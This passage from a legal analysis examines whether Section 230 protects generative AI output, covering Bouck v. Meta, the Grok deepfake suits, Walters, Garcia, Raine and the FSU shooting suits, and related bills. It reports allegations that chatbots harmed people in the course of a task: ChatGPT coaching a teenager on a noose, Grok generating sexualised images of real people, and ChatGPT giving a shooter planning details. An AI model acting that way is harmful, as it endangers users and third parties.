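The clearest ruling on generative AI so far came in *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, a case about advertisements. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of the decision, which Chief Judge Richard Seeborg issued on 24 March 2026. Fraudsters had advertised investment groups on Facebook and Instagram, using the names and faces of financial celebrities such as Kevin O'Leary of *Shark Tank*. People who responded joined WhatsApp groups, where fake advisers urged them to buy shares in the Chinese company China Liberal Education Holdings while the fraudsters' associates secretly sold. The share price fell from $7.90 to 15 cents in January 2025, and the investors said they had lost more than $300 million.

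The investors sued Meta over three of its advertising tools. One chose each advertisement's layout and placement, and another mixed and matched material that advertisers uploaded. The third, Advantage+ Creative, used generative AI to write new text and alter images. According to the complaint, the fraudsters used the tools to produce at least 86 variations of advertisements featuring Savita Subramanian, a strategist at Bank of America.

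Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the fraudsters had provided all the offending content. Seeborg disagreed, relying on an experiment in which a Reuters journalist asked Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement about earning 10% a week. The tool returned that message along with lines the journalist had not written, including "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and a promise of steady income from a "proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have written such lines without the fraudsters' inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". His reasoning answers the argument that the prompt supplies the content, at least where the model adds false promises.

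The ruling came early in the case, on Meta's motion to dismiss, when a judge has to take the complaint's allegations as true. Section 230 is also a defence that the defendant has to prove, so the investors needed only to show a factual dispute that could affect that defence. The Reuters experiment made it plausible that Meta's AI had written some of the advertisements in question, but Seeborg did not find that it had.

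On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a similar suit by financial professionals whose identities fraudsters had stolen. The complaint in *Suddeth v. Meta* accused Meta of using algorithms to spread the fraudulent advertisements, but did not allege that Meta's tools had helped write them. In his *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), he held that Section 230 barred any claim based on the advertisements' content, because the fraudsters alone had chosen to impersonate the plaintiffs. Under these two rulings, Meta keeps its protection if it uses AI to decide who sees a fraudulent advertisement, but may lose that protection if it uses AI to write the advertisement.

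Eric Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) offers one reading of *Bouck*, in which Section 230 covers verbatim copies of a source or a user's words but not new material from a model. That reading is broader than Seeborg needed, because the new text he was considering was itself allegedly fraudulent. A fair summary of someone else's accusation would raise a question he did not face.

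Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, object that a generative tool works the same way whether or not the advertiser is honest, and so is as neutral as a tool that suggests keywords. But a keyword tool leaves the advertiser to choose the words, and in any case the material contribution test depends on what the service added. They argue more persuasively that Seeborg could have said only that Meta materially contributed to the advertisements, and that by calling the language Meta's own creation he may have made direct liability easier to establish. Someone who sues a company for helping another person's fraud generally has to prove that the company knew about the fraud, while some claims against the maker of a false statement, such as false advertising under federal law, do not require intent. The three lawyers place the case in California's Central District, but the caption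 on the court's orders shows the Northern District.

Less than three months after the investors' success, Seeborg dismissed their suit on 11 June, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (2026). A 1998 statute bars large class actions under state law over false statements connected with buying or selling securities. Meta argued that the statute covered this suit if it had helped to write the advertisements, and Seeborg agreed. The theory that Meta had helped to write them was the same one that had earlier defeated its Section 230 defence. The dismissal does not prevent a new suit on other grounds.

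The June order also reveals a problem the investors would have faced at trial. Seeborg identified the claim that celebrities were endorsing the groups as the false statement that mattered, but in *Suddeth* he had attributed that deception entirely to the fraudsters. If the evidence had shown that the fraudsters supplied the fake endorsements and Meta's AI added only generic sales talk, Meta might have regained its protection.

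### Other rulings and the Grok suits

Before *Bouck*, Judge P. Casey Pitts of the same court had already let a businessman sue Meta over cryptocurrency advertisements that impersonated him. In that case, *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), it was unclear how far Meta's tools had determined what the advertisements looked like. The complaint mentioned generative AI, but Pitts relied on how the tools optimised advertisements and said little about who writes a model's text.

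Pitts now has a case that raises the question more directly, involving Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In December 2025 the social network X opened Grok's image generator to all its users, who could tag the chatbot under a stranger's photograph and ask it to undress the person. Grok posted the results publicly. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes a woman who posted a fully clothed picture of herself on 2 January 2026 and found a sexualised version the next day. She and three others are suing xAI in a proposed class action. Users asked for these images, as in the hardest version of the accountant example, but Grok generated the nudity. On Seeborg's reasoning, xAI would be a creator of the images no matter how explicit the request was.

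No judge in the Grok cases appears to have ruled on that argument. Pitts refused in September to pause the suit or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reports a new complaint, filed on 18 November by the founder of the website MuslimGirl, who alleges that Grok removed her hijab in images that X hid from her but left visible to everyone else.

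An earlier ruling involving X and xAI does not settle whether a chatbot's answer is someone else's information, because the case concerned intimate images that users had posted, not images that Grok had generated. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) published an excerpt in which the judge refused to let the plaintiff use the intellectual property exception to avoid Section 230. The decision applied the ordinary rule for third-party content.

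As of early December 2026, no federal appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers generative AI output. In July, another judge dismissed two more stock-fraud suits against Meta under the same securities statute, and the investors appealed, according to Mealey's *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (2026). The appeals court could resolve those cases without ruling on Section 230. The limit on early appeals from *California v. Meta* will also likely delay an answer from the Ninth Circuit.

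In 2026 a court in Munich held that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, are Google's own statements. Germany has no Section 230, and the ruling does not bind American judges. But the court rejected, for one widely used product, the comparison Miers relied on between an AI summary and an ordinary search result.

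## Lawsuits and bills since the testimony

Altman told Hawley he thought people could already sue OpenAI. Within three weeks, in June 2023, Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued the company for defamation. OpenAI has since faced suits over suicides, delusions and a mass shooting. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) notes that many disputes over chatbots have centered on legal theories that do not depend on Section 230. The companies have mostly argued about fault, duty, free speech and whether software is a product.

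### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint that a gun-rights group had filed against Washington state's attorney general. The complaint did not involve Walters, but ChatGPT described it as accusing him of fraud and embezzlement. Riehl checked the claim, found it was false and did not publish it.

The court refused to dismiss the suit, so OpenAI had to gather evidence and ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Judge Tracie Cason granted it on 19 May 2025. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) explains that ChatGPT had warned users that it sometimes gets things wrong, and that Riehl admitted he had not believed the output.

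Cason also held that Walters had failed to prove even negligence, the minimum fault that a private person suing for defamation must usually show. A public figure must show actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) argued that Walters was a nationally known public figure, and Cason agreed. Walters had also conceded that he suffered no actual damages.

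Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, reads the opinion as implying that a developer that takes steps against false outputs cannot have acted with actual malice. That rule would be generous to a company that keeps repeating a particular falsehood after its victim complains. In 2025, the activist Robby Starbuck accused Meta of this, saying its chatbot kept linking him to the January 6 Capitol riot after he objected. Meta settled within months. Walters had an unusually weak case because the only known reader disbelieved the libel. If a reader had acted on it, the disclaimers would have been much less useful to OpenAI.

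### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself that February after talking with the chatbots for months. Her claims included negligence, defective design and failure to warn.

The company's first defence in its January 2025 motion to dismiss was free speech, according to teaching slides from George Mason University (2026). The company cited older cases in which courts had rejected suits blaming deaths on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game *Dungeons & Dragons*. It also argued that the public has a right to receive speech, whatever its source. This argument let the company invoke the First Amendment without saying that it had written the chatbot's words, which would have been awkward if it later sought protection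 under Section 230.

Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed in May 2025 and was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), by the free-speech group FIRE, urged an immediate appeal on the question. The free-speech defence is stronger than Conway's ruling might suggest, because people use chatbots to get ideas and information. But even if output is speech, a court would have to decide whether a particular claim punishes an idea or a dangerous design.

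Conway drew a similar line when the company argued that its app was not a product. Strict product liability makes a manufacturer responsible for a defect even if the manufacturer was careful, but courts have generally refused to apply it to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim by two people who became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. Conway treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's complaints about the app's design, but not for her complaints about the ideas it expressed. A missing age check is a matter of design, but a chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager is harder to classify because the alleged design flaw appears in what the chatbot says.

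The case settled in early 2026, before an appeals court could rule on either point. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* states that the judge had rejected a Section 230 immunity defence. That appears to be a mistake. Pete Furlong of the Center for Humane Technology, who worked on the case, told Fortune (2025) that the company had not raised that defence.

### Raine v. OpenAI

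Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, and Altman personally, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself that April. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), they alleged that ChatGPT had guided him through tying a noose and offered to help write a suicide note. Their *First Amended Complaint* pleads, among other claims, defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence.

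In its answer on 25 November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and said the chatbot had directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times. It also blamed his misuse of the product, saying he had broken three of its terms of use, which required parental consent for users under 18 and banned both use for self-harm and attempts to get round safeguards. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act."

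This defence closely follows Altman's written answer of June 2023, in which he counted clear rules in a developer's favour and evasion of safeguards against the user. The defence is weaker under California law than that answer might suggest. A manufacturer there has to anticipate foreseeable misuse, and OpenAI expected people to have conversations about suicide, so it had built safeguards for them. On the day the suit was filed, it said those safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A jury can still reduce damages for a user's share of the fault, so the misuse argument could lower an award without defeating the claim.

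The terms of use are more useful to OpenAI as evidence of how it told people to use ChatGPT than as a waiver of the family's rights. California generally lets minors cancel their contracts, and Adam's parents, who are suing partly for their own loss, may never have accepted the terms.

### OpenAI pleads Section 230

When the Raines sued OpenAI, Semafor wrote that the "big question" was whether the company would invoke Section 230, given what Altman had told the Senate. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal that the section did not apply because OpenAI was the publisher of ChatGPT's output.

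In its November answer, OpenAI argued that Section 230 barred the family's claims, according to NBC News's *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* and The Verge's *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*. Both reports paraphrase the defence, so they don't show how OpenAI worded it or whether it covered every claim. *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, describes the answer as a joint filing by OpenAI and Altman. If so, Altman has personally used Section 230 as a defence after calling it the wrong framework.

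A defendant can list a defence in its answer without asking a judge to rule on it. In California, a defendant can deny all of a complaint's allegations together, but it must separately plead any new matter that would defeat the claim, and it risks losing a defence it leaves out. Lawyers therefore list many defences, including ones that conflict with each other, and can later drop them or never argue them. By signing the answer, they certify only that each legal argument has support in existing law or is a reasonable argument for changing it. A court would consider Section 230 when one side filed a motion about it or the case went to trial, and OpenAI would then have to prove that the harmful information came from someone else.

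Altman had told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming Section 230's protection, but he did not promise that it never would. By November 2025, the company was claiming that protection in its pleading, which preserved the option of arguing that Adam, or the people who wrote ChatGPT's training data, provided the information that harmed him. Lawyers would have had good reason to include this defense even if they thought it would probably fail. No court appears to have ruled on it.

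In February 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated Raine with eleven other suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, as MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported. The plaintiffs say ChatGPT encouraged suicide or reinforced delusions. Five of the eight cases in the original request for coordination concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In late 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

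### The Florida State University shooting

A gunman killed two people at Florida State University on 17 April 2025. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was one of those killed, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, in federal court in May 2026. *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) reports that state authorities had disclosed that ChatGPT gave the shooter information about guns, ammunition, and the time and place that would produce the most victims. In her complaint, Joshi anticipates a Section 230 defence and argues that OpenAI has no immunity because the company created and trained the model and runs it as an active conversational product (News4JAX, 2026).

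In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A negligence claim fails if the defendant owed the victims no duty of care, however carelessly it acted. American law generally does not require one person to protect another from a criminal, with exceptions for certain relationships, such as that between a therapist and a dangerous patient.

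Joshi's best response is that OpenAI did more than fail to warn. Florida's Supreme Court held in *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992) that a person whose conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk owes a duty to those within it. On that view, the relevant conduct is running a system that helps a user plan an attack. OpenAI's argument is stronger if each question looked innocent, and weaker if the conversation as a whole revealed a plan. Even if OpenAI owed a duty, Joshi would still have to show that its answers contributed to the killings and were not just facts the shooter could easily have found elsewhere.

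Other victims have also sued, including Reese Gourley, a survivor who filed suit in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI moved in October to dismiss three suits over the shooting, arguing that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. Joshi has separately argued that the First Amendment does not protect the company. Published summaries of OpenAI's motions do not mention Section 230, so it is unclear whether the company raised that defence. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

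State governments have now joined the private plaintiffs. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and that many of the claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta.

### OpenAI's positions on liability bills

OpenAI has supported some new rules for AI, but it has resisted broad state liability. In August 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and let the state's attorney general sue those that did not. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill would slow innovation and that Congress should handle such risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House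 for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government.

OpenAI was more welcoming to a narrower California law, SB 243, which sets safety rules for companion chatbots and lets people injured by violations sue. After Governor Newsom signed it in October 2025, OpenAI praised it as a meaningful step for AI safety.

In spring 2026, OpenAI testified in support of an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect developers of advanced AI models from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. The protection would apply if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. OpenAI said this approach would reduce serious risks and help avoid a patchwork of state rules.

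The bill resembles Altman's 2023 proposal, but it protects developers considerably more than IBM's reasonable care standard would. Under the bill, a developer that was merely negligent could escape liability for a catastrophe. The protection would not cover a case like Raine, because the harm was far below the bill's threshold.

### Removing the immunity

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act on 14 June 2023, four weeks after Altman's hearing. It would have added an exception to Section 230 for civil claims and criminal charges when the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by an online service. The bill would not have created a new right to sue, so Walters would still have had to prove fault and Joshi would still need to establish a duty.

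The main objection was to the word "involves". TechFreedom, a technology policy group, led a coalition that warned senators about the bill's breadth. Suppose the restaurant website from earlier uses AI to translate its reviews, and a diner's libel appears in both languages. Under the material contribution test, the site should keep its protection if the translation is accurate, since the diner supplied the accusation. Under the bill, the restaurant could argue that the exception applied because the site's conduct involved generative AI. A site that used a language model to screen posts might face a similar argument if the model missed a libel. The bill kept the separate protection for removing objectionable material in good faith, but that would not help a site sued over what it left up.

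The sponsors repeated Blumenthal's warning about social media from the hearing and said victims deserved their day in court. This is a good argument against immunity for a chatbot's own inventions, but it does not justify extending the exception to a user's words. A narrower bill could have removed protection only for material that the AI added.

In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure any senator can block. Ted Cruz objected, citing the risk to American AI development. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

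### Creating liability

Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in September 2025. Later that month Durbin and Hawley introduced the Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act. It would create the federal right to sue that Hawley had proposed to Altman. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could bring claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous products. A business that deploys someone else's AI could also be liable, particularly if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it.

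The bill would remove some defences that companies have used since 2023. It defines AI systems as products, which would largely end OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not one, and it restricts contract terms that waive or unreasonably limit liability. Plaintiffs would still have to prove that the system caused the harm, and the First Amendment would still apply. Section 230 could remain a defence, since courts apply it to federal civil claims as well as state ones.

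This bill defines AI more broadly than the 2023 bill, covering software that makes predictions or recommendations as well as software that generates text. An ordinary shopping site's recommendation tool could qualify. The breadth of the definition matters less than in the earlier bill, since the site would lose no existing immunity and a claimant would still have to show a defect and an injury. But a small developer might struggle to pay for a defence even if it won. The bill would also let states impose stricter rules, so companies would not get the single national standard they want.

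Hawley answered that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures a child, and that AI companies should be treated the same way. Durbin said the threat of lawsuits would make companies design for safety. The comparison works well when the alleged defect is a missing safeguard, but less well when it is a true statement that somebody later used to commit a crime, which is how OpenAI describes the Florida case.

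Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would give developers conditional immunity when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools, provided the developers disclose how their models work and where they fail. She argues that a trained professional who understands a tool's limits should be responsible for relying on it. But under the bill, a patient harmed by a hidden flaw might be able to sue only the doctor, even if the doctor had not been careless. In December 2025, Durbin and Graham introduced a bill to repeal Section 230 entirely two years after enactment. Repeal would end the dispute over whether it covers AI, but would also remove the protection for websites that host users' posts.

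None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any that do not pass by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will have to be reintroduced in the next one.
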